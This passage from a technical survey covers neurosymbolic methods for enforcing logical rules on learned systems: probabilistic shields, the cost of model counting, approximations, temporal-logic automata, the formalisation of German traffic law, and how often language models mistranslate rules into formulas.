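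Risk also grows with the length of the run. A risk of 0.1% per step becomes 63% over 1,000 independent steps. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend stating a probabilistic guarantee for a fixed period, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. All these calculations also assume that the shield has the agent's correct state, which a car with a camera must infer from images.

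### When several agents learn at once

A model is especially hard to provide when the environment contains other learning agents, because their behaviour changes during training. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each agent its own probabilistic logic shield. They prove that the shielded policies, acting together, are at least as safe as the originals by each agent's own rules, though only in expectation and not at every step. They also claim that the shielded policies are strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy violates its shield, but this needs a further condition, because a shield changes nothing when all the actions an agent might take are equally unsafe. Since each agent is judged by its own rules, two cars could still both move into the same free gap in traffic unless their rules take account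 of each other.

The rules in their experiments were mostly about cooperation. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn 5 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone receives a penalty. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned 1.99. A shield that forbade hares left them only one action, so they earned 5.00. A harder test used a shield that specified stags 60% of the time and hares 40%. The agents came close, hunting stags 58% of the time, although results varied between runs.

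In a version played on a grid, where agents have to find the stag and each other, a strong shield raised the number of stags caught per episode from 0.09 to 77. It also doubled the number of penalties for hunting alone, from 5.5 to 11.1. In groups of five, cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents. It rose most when all five shared network parameters, which led unshielded agents to cooperate more too. Chatterji and Acar also tried a game in which players contribute to a common fund. When the fund paid back on average half of what the players put in, a shield that made its agent contribute every time lowered the group's average earnings, and more shielded agents lowered them further.

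## How fast does the cost grow as rules get larger?

In the worst case, the time needed to count the worlds that satisfy a rule grows exponentially with the number of symbols. Many rules that people write take much less time, depending mostly on how their clauses share symbols. Compiling a rule takes time only once, but evaluating it adds time for every training example and, in a shield, before every action.

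### What the complexity results mean

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether any world satisfies a formula is in NP because a computer can quickly check a single world. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the worlds that satisfy the formula. #P-complete problems are among the hardest in #P, and a fast algorithm for one of them could be used to solve every problem in the class quickly. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

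Exact weighted model counting is #P-complete, and Maene and colleagues show that computing its exact gradient is too. Each derivative is a difference of two counts, so gradients are no harder to compute than counts. A program that could find gradients quickly could also count quickly, because if t is a symbol that doesn't appear in the rule φ, the derivative of the count for "φ and t" with respect to t's probability is the count for φ.

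Networks can learn from rough gradients, so an approximation might be enough. However, approximating either the count or its derivatives is NP-hard under the usual standard, which requires a relative error of at most ε except with some small probability δ. For the count, this is because an estimate with a relative error below 100% is zero only if the true count is zero, so it shows whether the rule can be satisfied at all.

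A limit on the absolute error is much easier to meet, but it can be useless for training. If the true count is one in a billion, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a billion, but the network can learn nothing from it. Maene and colleagues found that some existing estimators achieve low variance by returning gradients of zero.

All these results concern the hardest rules of a given size. They mean that no known compiler is guaranteed to finish quickly on every rulebook an engineer might write, but a particular rulebook may still compile in seconds.

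### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how tightly the parts of a rule are connected. For a rule written as clauses, it is based on arrangements that place the symbols in overlapping groups, called bags, and link the bags into a tree. The symbols of each clause must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given symbol must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

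The stopping rule (¬P ∨ S) ∧ (¬R ∨ S) needs two bags, {P, S} and {R, S}, so its treewidth is 1. The treewidth stays at 1 even if the car must stop for twenty hazards, because each hazard only adds another bag of two. A 9×9 Sudoku has a treewidth of at least 20, because each cell must differ from twenty others, which forces some bag to hold at least 21 cells.

*On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (Razgon, 2013) compares the sizes of two kinds of circuit, SDDs and OBDDs. For a rule with n symbols and treewidth k, the size of an SDD is at most proportional to 2^k × n, while the best known limit for an OBDD was n^k. With 100 symbols and a treewidth of 10, 2^k × n is about 100,000 and n^k is 10^20. Razgon also constructed rules for which OBDDs grow faster than any polynomial, although SDDs grow no faster than n³.

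In *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm that compiles a rule in time proportional to its length and exponential only in its treewidth. They also prove a lower bound for rules without negation in which clauses have a bounded length and each symbol appears in a bounded number of clauses. Every decomposable circuit for these rules is exponentially large in the treewidth, so no compiler that produces such circuits can avoid the exponential growth.

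A rule with high treewidth can still compile to a small circuit. If exactly one of n outputs must be true, every pair of outputs shares a clause, so the treewidth is n − 1, but a circuit that keeps two running values has size proportional to n. The lower bound does not apply because each output appears in about n clauses.

The encoding of a rule can matter just as much. For adding handwritten numbers, the circuits Maene and colleagues tested had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and about a million for three. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* adds a symbol for each carry, as in written addition. Each column then involves only its own digits and the carries on either side, so the clauses form a chain and the treewidth stays constant. With this encoding and a suitable grouping of the symbols, exact circuits scaled well as the numbers got longer.

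### Looking further ahead

Shields that plan ahead become expensive quickly. Yang and colleagues measured the cost of their Pacman shield when it checked for ghosts one, two, three and four steps ahead:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (seconds) | Evaluation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
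| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 |

The second and third steps of lookahead each made the circuit eight or nine times larger, and the fourth made it 45 times larger. The four-step circuit is still tiny compared with the trillion or so combinations of 40 sensor readings, but evaluating it once takes 27 seconds. Compiling in advance doesn't reduce that time, and at four steps evaluation is slower than compilation. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed one evaluation, a one-step shield would add less than two hours to training, and a four-step shield would add about 190 days. Yang and colleagues report no safety results for four steps.

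### Faster hardware

Better software can make evaluation much faster. KLay evaluated the circuit for 12×12 Warcraft maps, which is three times the size of the four-step shield, about 7,000 times faster than an ordinary processor handling one node at a time. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits were too sparse for graphics processors, since the largest ones contain fewer than one in a million of the possible connections between layers. KLay also cut one round of DeepProbLog's training on two-digit sums from 323 seconds to 1.25.

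A speed-up of this size would probably make the four-step shield usable. However, if each further step made the circuit 45 times larger, a 7,000-fold speed-up would offset the growth from only a little over two more steps. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues more generally that acceleration makes a circuit faster to run but does not reduce the underlying combinatorial complexity or the work of building the circuit.

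Several newer systems continue this work. *DeepLog* (2026) is a general framework for neurosymbolic programs that uses KLay as its engine. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also describes Lobster, which translates logic programs for graphics processors, and Dolphin, which keeps the symbolic reasoning on the ordinary processor and moves only the arithmetic to the graphics processor. *XLOG* keeps the data on the graphics processor to avoid repeated copying. Its developers expect this to help with large workloads that reuse the same circuit many times. On small tasks such as adding digits, copying takes only about 10% of a training step.

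### Sampling worlds

If a rule is too large to compile, a program can draw random worlds from the network's probabilities and record how often they satisfy the rule. The estimate is right on average, and checking each world is fast. The difficulty comes at the start of training, when the network gives most symbols a probability near one half. Suppose that only one assignment of n undecided symbols satisfies the rule. A random draw has to get every symbol right, so its chance of success is

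½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^(−n)

If only one assignment of true and false values satisfies a rule, a uniformly random draw has about a one in a million chance of finding it with twenty symbols, and one in a quadrillion with fifty. If no draw succeeds, the estimated gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. For a fixed number of symbols, the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the number of satisfying assignments. With twenty symbols and one satisfying assignment, estimating the count to within 10% with 95% confidence takes roughly 400 million draws.

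Sampling gets easier as the network becomes confident. Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers and compared sampled gradients with exact ones during training. The sampled gradients were useless for roughly the first 700 steps, then became close to the exact ones. But the network was trained on exact gradients, so the experiment does not show that it could have reached that point with sampled ones.

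Labelling some of the symbols is of limited help, because in the worst case the network must already be right about all but a fixed number of them, however large the rule is. A network that is right about 95% of its symbols leaves one undecided in a rule with twenty symbols, but fifty in a rule with a thousand.

Maene and colleagues propose WeightME, an estimator that avoids wasted draws by sampling only worlds that satisfy the rule. It finds these worlds with a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. For a symbol with probability p, a draw contributes 1/p if the symbol is true and −1/(1 − p) if it is false. The average of these contributions is the derivative of the logarithm of the count. In the stopping example, the car stops in 96.7% of satisfying draws, so the average for S is 0.967/0.7 − 0.033/0.3, or 1.27, which matches the exact value.

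The number of draws WeightME needs does not grow with the size of the rule, as long as the rule changes the symbol's probability by at least some fixed amount. But finding a world that satisfies the rule is NP-hard, and drawing such worlds with exactly the right frequencies is as hard as counting them. With a sampler of proven accuracy, the number of solver calls per gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of symbols. For their experiments, Maene and colleagues used a faster sampler that passes statistical tests but has no proof of accuracy.

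### Counting part of the worlds

Another approach is to keep only the k most probable ways of satisfying the rule. There are two ways to satisfy the stopping rule: the car stops (probability 0.7), or there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light (0.08). Keeping only the more probable one gives a count of 0.7, close to the true 0.724. However, the derivatives for P and R become zero, because the formula no longer contains them. Finding the k most probable ways is itself NP-hard. Valentin and colleagues point out that k doesn't directly control the error, which depends on how much probability the method discards.

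A partial count can even push the network in the wrong direction. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025), in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, give an example with three symbols. The rule is (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C), and the probabilities are 0.99 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.65 for C. The exact count is 0.65175. If the compiler runs out of time before it reaches the case where A and B are both false, the partial circuit gives 0.6485, only half a percent too low.

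The derivative for A is the count with A true minus the count with A false. With A true, both circuits give 0.65. With A false, the exact count is 0.825, but the partial circuit gives only 0.5 because all the missing worlds have A false. The true derivative is therefore −0.175, while the partial circuit gives +0.15. Training on the partial circuit would raise the probability of A when it should lower it.

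Dierckx and colleagues solve this by building a second circuit from the same interrupted search. It adds up the worlds already known to break the rule and subtracts the total from 1, which gives an upper bound on the count. In this example, the upper bound is 0.6535 and its derivative is −0.35. The average of the two derivatives is −0.10, which has the correct sign. They prove that the error of this average is limited by the gap between the two bounds and the difference between their derivatives. Building both circuits added almost nothing to the running time for most formulas.

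In their experiments, the method helped on some problems but not all. They trained the probabilities in three Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables that influence one another. On the network called pigs, with 50 seconds of compilation per formula, the average error was 0.003 with both the lower- and upper-bound circuits and 0.020 with the lower bound alone. On munin, the lower bound alone did better (0.036 against 0.066). On both networks, training only on formulas that compiled completely within ten minutes gave worse results than either approach, partly because it left out the hard formulas. None of these tests involved a network that processes images. In their summary for general readers, *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (AIhub, 2026), Dierckx and colleagues add that the bounds can be loose and that tight ones can still take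 a long time to compute.

Valentin and colleagues calculate similar bounds without building a circuit. Their program, ApproxDPNL, assigns one symbol at a time and asks whether the rule is already certain to hold or to fail. For the stopping rule, it could proceed as follows:

1. Before any symbol has a value, the count lies between 0 and 1.
2. If the car stops, the rule holds whatever the other symbols are. The lower bound rises to 0.7.
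3. If the car drives on and there is a red light, the rule fails. This case has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the upper bound falls to 0.73.
4. The program can stop here and report 0.715, knowing that the error is at most 0.015. If it goes on to check for a pedestrian, both bounds reach 0.724.

The bounds are correct no matter when the program stops, but they may be too wide to be useful. In a test on 4×4 grids of handwritten digits, a network learned to judge whether each grid was a valid Sudoku. With a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, its accuracy was 53%, close to chance. With 0.08 seconds it was 88%, and longer limits improved it little.

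### Ignoring some connections, or learning the answer

Multiplying the probabilities of separate clauses is fast, but it ignores the symbols the clauses share. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) starts from this approximation and corrects the worst errors during training. At regular intervals, the program pauses training and measures the mutual information between each pair of clauses that share a symbol, which is how much knowing whether one clause holds reveals about the other. It then compiles the most strongly connected pairs into joint circuits and still treats the rest as independent. For the stopping rule, joining the two clauses would correct the count from 0.686 to 0.724. On a large rule, the budget runs out while many connections are still missing.

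A neural network can also learn to estimate the count. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) generates training data for such a network from the rule itself. It samples probabilities for the symbols, draws a world from them and computes the answer for that world with the ordinary symbolic program. From many such examples, a prediction network learns to estimate the probability of each answer directly from the symbols' probabilities. The perception network then trains through this prediction network instead of a circuit.

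The method added numbers of up to 15 digits and got 76% of the sums correct. A classifier that recognises 99% of single digits would get about 74% of such sums right, so the approximation reduced accuracy little here. Ordinary addition produced the final answers in this result, and accuracy fell to between 55% and 62% when the prediction network produced them instead. Van Krieken and colleagues estimated that exact inference would have to check about 10^15 options for each 15-digit sum, but the later encoding with carries avoids this enumeration.

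Errors in the prediction network also distort the gradients. On Warcraft maps, A-NeSI found a lowest-cost path 94.6% of the time on 12×12 grids but only 17.1% of the time on 30×30 grids. Adding gradients from random sampling raised the 30×30 result to 67.6% on average. Six of the ten runs reached at least 93%, and the other four stalled around 25%.

### Do rough gradients suffice?

Maene and colleagues compared many of these methods on formulas from model counting competitions and on the ROAD-R rules about road scenes. They kept only formulas that exact solvers could handle, so they knew the true gradients. The table gives the average cosine similarity between estimated and true gradients at the start of training. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

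| Method | Competition 2021 | Competition 2022 | Competition 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 draws | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Multiplying clause probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Semantic strengthening | timed out | timed out | timed out | 0.90 |
| 100 best ways to satisfy the rule | timed out | timed out | timed out | 0.69 |
| Random sampling, 10,000 draws | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

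"Timed out" means that at least one formula took longer than five minutes. None of the solver-based approximations fully matched the exact compiler d4 on the competition formulas, even though they were supposed to require less computation.

An inaccurate gradient can still lead to a good solution eventually, so Maene and colleagues also ran the fast approximations for up to 10,000 steps, trying to raise the probability of satisfying the rule as far as possible. They chose 33 formulas with fewer than 1,000 symbols, which exact solvers can easily handle. None of the approximations succeeded consistently, and labelling some of the symbols did not solve the problem.

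This is strong evidence against assuming that networks tolerate errors well enough for an approximation to work. It is weaker evidence about the rules people write for a car or a robot, because the competition formulas are meant to be difficult. On ROAD-R, simply multiplying the clauses gave a similarity of 0.92. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* likewise found that this shortcut was enough to learn digits from Sudoku grids. The shortcut did much worse on arithmetic, and the paper suggests that carries are the reason. Neighbouring columns must have the same value for the carry between them, but treating the columns as independent allows the values to differ.

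### The largest rules in 2025 and 2026

Sudoku gives a good idea of the current limits. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, from November 2026, reports that SDD compilers can handle the rules for 4×4 boards but not for 6×6 boards, which have about 28 million valid solutions. The compiler d4, which follows no fixed grouping of symbols, can manage 6×6. No existing compiler can handle 9×9, although people solve such puzzles over breakfast. (Solving one puzzle requires a single valid grid, whereas the count covers all of them.)

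The paper's own method, APRICOT, does produce estimates for 9×9 boards. It represents the table of valid worlds as a chain with one link per cell, and each link holds a small matrix for every digit the cell could contain. Combining clauses makes these matrices larger, so the method compresses them to stay within a size limit. The resulting counts were far more accurate than those from multiplying clauses. But after heavy compression, some circuits gave a good total while failing to distinguish valid boards from invalid ones, so an accurate count doesn't by itself show that the circuit still represents the rule.

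Valentin and colleagues report exact training on the addition of four-digit handwritten numbers without the carry encoding, with about six seconds of reasoning per example. DeepProbLog ran out of time at three digits. ApproxDPNL reached eight digits with an average accuracy of 72%, though results varied widely between runs. A-NeSI got 70% and was more than fifty times faster. When both started from a network that could already read digits, ApproxDPNL classified 9×9 boards as valid or invalid with 76% accuracy, compared with 72% for A-NeSI.

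Exact circuits scale to much larger rules when the rules have a helpful structure. The circuit for 12×12 Warcraft maps is fast enough for routine training. The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on 30×30 maps, but *Casper* could handle them.

### Which approximations keep a hard guarantee?

Random sampling, WeightME and semantic strengthening only estimate a gradient for training. Even with a perfect estimate, the trained network would make predictions without applying the rule. The same is true of keeping the k best worlds or using two bounds during training.

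An engineer could also put a partial circuit inside a constraint layer. Every world in a lower-bound circuit satisfies the rule, so a layer restricted to those worlds could not produce a violation. However, it would forbid valid outputs that the compiler had not reached, perhaps including the only sensible one. An upper-bound circuit would not be safe to use this way, because it also permits unchecked worlds. A compressed circuit like APRICOT's would also be unsafe, because it can give a forbidden world a nonzero value close to zero.

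The bounds from ApproxDPNL instead guarantee that the true probability lies within a stated range. A probabilistic shield could use the lower bound as its estimate of an action's safety. The estimate would then never exceed the true probability given the shield's rules and sensor probabilities, but the shield might reject useful actions when the range is wide.

A-NeSI can guarantee valid outputs with an optional component called a symbolic pruner. The network chooses the parts of its answer one by one, and the pruner gives probability zero to any choice that would make a valid answer impossible. For the sum of two single digits, if the first digit of the answer is 1, the pruner excludes 9 as the second digit because the largest possible sum is 18. The guarantee depends only on the pruner, so it holds even if the network is poorly trained. For some rules, though, checking whether a valid answer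 is still possible is as hard as the satisfiability problem.

An engineer can also train with any approximation and then check the output. Checking one complete world takes time proportional to the length of the rule, even when counting all the valid worlds is infeasible. If the output fails, a solver can search for a permitted alternative, as one did for the ROAD-R rules. A car can also avoid this search by keeping a fallback that is always permitted, such as stopping under the stopping rule.

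## Which rules that people write can be put into this form?

Propositional logic uses a fixed list of true-or-false symbols. This is enough to express the stopping rule, but most traffic rules also mention things such a list leaves out, like every vehicle nearby, a distance in metres or what happened a moment ago. Researchers have found ways to add all of these. Vague words and unwritten exceptions are harder, because whoever writes the formula has to settle questions the rule leaves open.

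### Objects and numbers

The rule "stop for every pedestrian on the crossing" applies to however many pedestrians there are. First-order logic expresses it with a variable: for every x, if x is a pedestrian on the crossing, the car stops. To get back to propositional logic, a program makes one copy of the rule for each object in the scene. Three pedestrians give

(¬P₁ ∨ S) ∧ (¬P₂ ∨ S) ∧ (¬P₃ ∨ S)

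"Every" turns into "and", while "some" would turn into "or". This rule stays easy to compile because its copies share only the symbol S.

Relations between objects require many more copies. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated parts of German traffic law into logic, using symbols such as "vehicle i is in front of vehicle j". With twenty vehicles, that symbol alone needs 380 copies, one for each ordered pair. Their rule about merging in turn involves three vehicles, so it needs 342 copies even if one of the three is always the self-driving car. The circuit also needs a fixed number of objects, so an engineer has to set a maximum in advance or recompile when the scene changes. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian has no symbol and is not covered by any copy of the rule.

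For a rule about numbers, such as "keep a safe distance", the simplest solution is to do the arithmetic outside the logic. Esterle and colleagues calculate the safe distance with an ordinary program and give the formula a single symbol, "i has a safe distance to the preceding vehicle". This works well if the measurements are accurate. If they are uncertain, symbols for related numbers can contradict each other. Suppose a sensor gives a probability of 0.75 that the gap is at least 25 metres and 0.5 that it is at least 30. Treating the two as independent gives a probability of 0.125 that the gap is both at least 30 metres and less than 25, which is impossible, so the engineer has to add a rule to exclude this case.

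Weighted model integration avoids the problem by keeping the numbers as numbers. For each combination b of true-or-false symbols, it integrates the probability density w over the numerical values x that satisfy the rule, and then adds up the results:

WMI(φ, w) = Σ ∫ w(x, b) dx

The rule "if there is a vehicle ahead, keep a gap of at least two seconds" means that, when there is a vehicle ahead, the gap in metres must be at least twice the speed in metres per second. Suppose there is a vehicle ahead with probability 0.8, and the gap and speed are equally likely to take any value from 20 to 40 metres and from 10 to 20 metres per second, respectively. If there is no vehicle ahead, the rule holds, which contributes 0.2. If there is one, the rule holds for half of the possible combinations of gap and speed, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.6.

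The ordinary weighted model count is the special case without numeric variables, so the integral is at least as hard to compute. Exact solvers also usually require linear inequalities. The two-second rule is linear, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a more realistic rule that accounts for braking distance would need an approximation.

### Order and time

A formula about a single moment, such as "if the light is red, do not go", does not fully capture the rule "after a red light, do not go until green". If a truck hides the light, the symbol for red becomes false and the formula permits the car to go, even though the light has not turned green.

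Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) can express the whole rule. A trace is a finite sequence of worlds, one for each time step. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, build its formulas from the usual logical connectives and two basic operators, X and U, from which they derive the others:

- X a ("next"): there is a next step, and a is true in it.
- a U b ("until"): b is true now or at a later step, and a is true at every step before that.
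- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
- G a ("globally"): a is true from now until the end of the trace.
- a W b ("weak until"): either a U b holds, or a stays true until the end.

The traffic-light rule is then

G(red → (¬go W green))

The rule uses the weak version of "until". With U, a drive that ended at a red light would break the rule because the light never turned green.

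A program can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as the trace unfolds. Three states are enough for this rule, assuming that the light never shows red and green together:

| Current state | What happens at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | the light is not red | Free |
| Free | the light is red and the car stays | Waiting |
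| Free | the light is red and the car goes | Broken |
| Waiting | the light is green | Free |
| Waiting | the light is not green and the car stays | Waiting |
| Waiting | the light is not green and the car goes | Broken |
| Broken | anything | Broken |

The automaton starts in Free, and a trace satisfies the rule if it ends in Free or Waiting. The car now has to stay behind the truck, because the automaton returns from Waiting to Free only on a green light.

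Each condition in the middle column is a small propositional formula, so a compiler can turn it into a circuit. Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, use this to run an automaton on uncertain symbols. At each step, the circuits compute the probability of every condition from the perception network's outputs. The probability α of being in state q is then

αₜ₊₁(q) = Σ αₜ(q′) × P(q′ → q)

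where the sum runs over all states q′, and P(q′ → q) is the probability of the condition for moving from q′ to q.

Suppose that at the first step the network gives 0.9 for red and 0.1 for neither red nor green, and the car stays. The automaton is then in Waiting with probability 0.9 and in Free with probability 0.1. At the second step a truck partly hides the light, and the network gives 0.1 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.6 for neither. If the car goes, it breaks the rule with probability

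0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

The formula about a single moment would put the risk at only 0.1.

Manginas and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the same result as adding up the probabilities of all traces that lead to a state. But the calculation treats perception at different steps as independent, even though successive camera images are related. If the truck hides the light for ten steps and at each step the network gives 0.1 for green and 0.9 for neither, the probability of Waiting falls from 1 to 0.35 without any new evidence of a green light.

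### How large automata get and what they have achieved

Andreoni and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the automaton's size is double-exponential in the size of the formula, so adding one symbol to the formula can square the number of states. Most rules stay far below this limit, but some that look simple need many states. An automaton for visiting three places in any order needs eight states, because it has to record which places the agent has already visited. Ten places need 1,024 states, or only eleven if the order is fixed.

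NeSyA was about a hundred times faster than DeepStochLog, an earlier probabilistic system, on synthetic driving sequences with at most five symbols and six states. A single training update on one 15-step sequence took DeepProbLog 140 seconds and NeSyA 0.02 seconds. On 30-step sequences, NeSyA's average accuracy was at least 94%, while the accuracy of an automaton based on fuzzy logic fell from 98% on the simplest pattern to 50%, no better than guessing, on the hardest. NeSyA also did well at recognising events in real surveillance video, although with only three test sequences the results varied widely between runs.

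Andreoni and colleagues evaluate the formula directly with fuzzy logic, without an automaton. Their method was about as accurate as NeSyA and scaled much better. But the result depends on the choice of fuzzy logic. Suppose a symbol has the value 0.99 at each of 100 steps. The value of "globally" is 0.99 if the program takes the minimum, 0.37 if it multiplies the values, and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, which subtracts each step's shortfall from 1.

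LTLf can express a duration such as "wait three seconds" only by counting steps. *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric or signal temporal logic for such rules, since both attach time intervals to their operators.

In reinforcement learning, automata often define what an agent should do. A reward machine is an automaton that issues rewards as it changes state, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. Someone normally has to supply a labelling function that detects the automaton's symbols in the environment. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) replaces this function with a neural network that learns from the rewards. In one task, the agent has to reach a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. It is given the automaton but not told what a pickaxe looks like. In small grid worlds, such agents earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks (the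 usual way to give a network memory) and nearly as much as agents that received the true symbols. The agents with learned symbols needed rewards for partial progress, because a single reward at the end gives too little information about which object is which.

Later work removed other assumptions:

- Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also learned the automaton from experience. Their agents generally did better than agents with recurrent networks, but they had to be told the true number of symbols.
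- Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, wrote the automaton's conditions as formulas about the raw observation, so no labelling function is necessary. Their results matched those of existing reward machines.
- *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn symbols for agents that have to carry out many different tasks.

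A reward, like a training penalty, only encourages an agent to follow the rule. For a hard restriction, the automaton has to run inside a shield that blocks any action leading to the Broken state. The automaton also has to come from a written rule, since one learned from rewards may differ from what people intended.

### What the formalisers of traffic law had to decide

Esterle and colleagues chose a narrow area, motorways and similar roads, and left out pedestrians, cyclists, road signs and poor visibility. Even so, they had to make many decisions that the law does not:

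| German traffic law | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | at least 10 km/h faster |
| Exceptions for dense traffic | eight or more vehicles within 20 metres |
| Do not speed up while being overtaken | no acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a vehicle within 3 metres on the left |
| Move back to the right "as soon as possible" | do not change lanes without a safe distance to the vehicle behind |

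The researchers took the 10 km/h figure from a court ruling about trucks and applied it to cars because they found no other figure. They found no usable value for dense traffic. The formula in the last row changes the legal duty, as they acknowledge, because a driver who stays in the left lane forever breaks the law but satisfies the formula. Broader words such as "reasonable" or "harm" leave even more open, because someone has to specify which outcomes count and how likely an action must be to cause them.

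Exceptions are easier to handle if the law lists them. The researchers add the opposite of each exception to the rule's condition. Their ban on passing on the right applies if

¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense traffic ∧ (¬built-up area ∨ motorway)

Without the brackets, the formula would ban passing on the right on every motorway, even in dense traffic. The law also makes an exception for deceleration lanes, but the final formula has no separate condition for it. Some legal researchers prefer defeasible logic, described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), in which contrary evidence can defeat a rule and a ranking determines which of two rules prevails. To turn such rules into a propositional circuit, an engineer has to work out the effect of the ranking beforehand.

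Sometimes the law doesn't rank conflicting rules. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other, because the law doesn't make merging an exception to the right of way. They formalised the merging rule and left the right of way for later. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes running the automata of different rules side by side to find such conflicts. A legislator or a court would still have to resolve them.

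Duties that depend on intention are hard to put into this form for a different reason. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. Under one of them, a driver must not cross the line in order to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. A camera records the same manoeuvre whatever the driver's purpose, so the formula needs a symbol for the purpose, and a learned policy may have nothing that corresponds to it.

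*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) defines deliberate action by an agent's choices instead of its intentions. It starts from the rule "do not hit someone from behind", which a car cannot obey if a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own. The revised rule forbids the car from deliberately ensuring a collision. In this logic, an agent deliberately ensures an outcome if its choice guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. Engineers can use this definition, although it leaves out much of what a court means by intent.

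The law does not always require perfect obedience either. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the United Kingdom's act on automated vehicles counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low". A bound on a probability suits the methods described so far, but someone still has to choose the bound, and it applies to actual infractions on the road, whether or not they appear in the system's symbols.

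### How often language models mistranslate rules

Writing formulas by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translate their twenty rules into the programming language Prolog. It got 15 right when prompted to describe the traffic scene first, and 11 or 12 with simpler methods. With so few rules, the gap between 15 and 12 could be due to chance. The model didn't define terms like "safe distance" numerically, and it tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a plain ban, which loses the part of the rule that needs an automaton.

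*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software projects, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of its attempts and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, on 63%. The hardest requirement, with only 17% correct, was a short one that allows manual override except under two conditions. The models typically wrote "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". That formula stays true even if someone overrides the system under a forbidden condition, because it only covers the case where neither condition holds. A similar mistake with "you may turn right except while pedestrians are crossing" would produce a rule that doesn't forbid turning while they cross.

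Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 random formulas, turned them into 5,900 English sentences and asked models to recover the formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68% and GPT-5.5 on 63%, and accuracy fell as the formulas and their automata grew. Random formulas are probably stranger than the rules people write, but Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, at 48%, on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where it also had to connect the words to the right symbols.

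*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) identifies this connection as the main difficulty for older models. GPT-4o got at most 15% of the paper's requirements right, and it often failed because it used symbols that did not exist. A system built for the task reached 28%.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate per rule makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long rulebook. If a model translated each of ROAD-R's 243 rules correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right only about 9% of the time.

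### Why a wrong formula binds as tightly as a right one

The compiler receives only the formula, not the sentence it was translated from. Suppose a translator reverses the stopping rule and writes S → (P ∨ R), "if the car stops, there is a pedestrian or a red light". In the eight-row table from the beginning, the only row that breaks this version is the one where the car stops on a clear road. The probability that the rule holds rises from 0.724 to 0.944, and the semantic loss falls from 0.32 to 0.06, so the system appears to be doing better. A constraint layer would forbid the car to stop when its symbols show a clear road and allow it to drive through a red light, and every output would still satisfy the formula.

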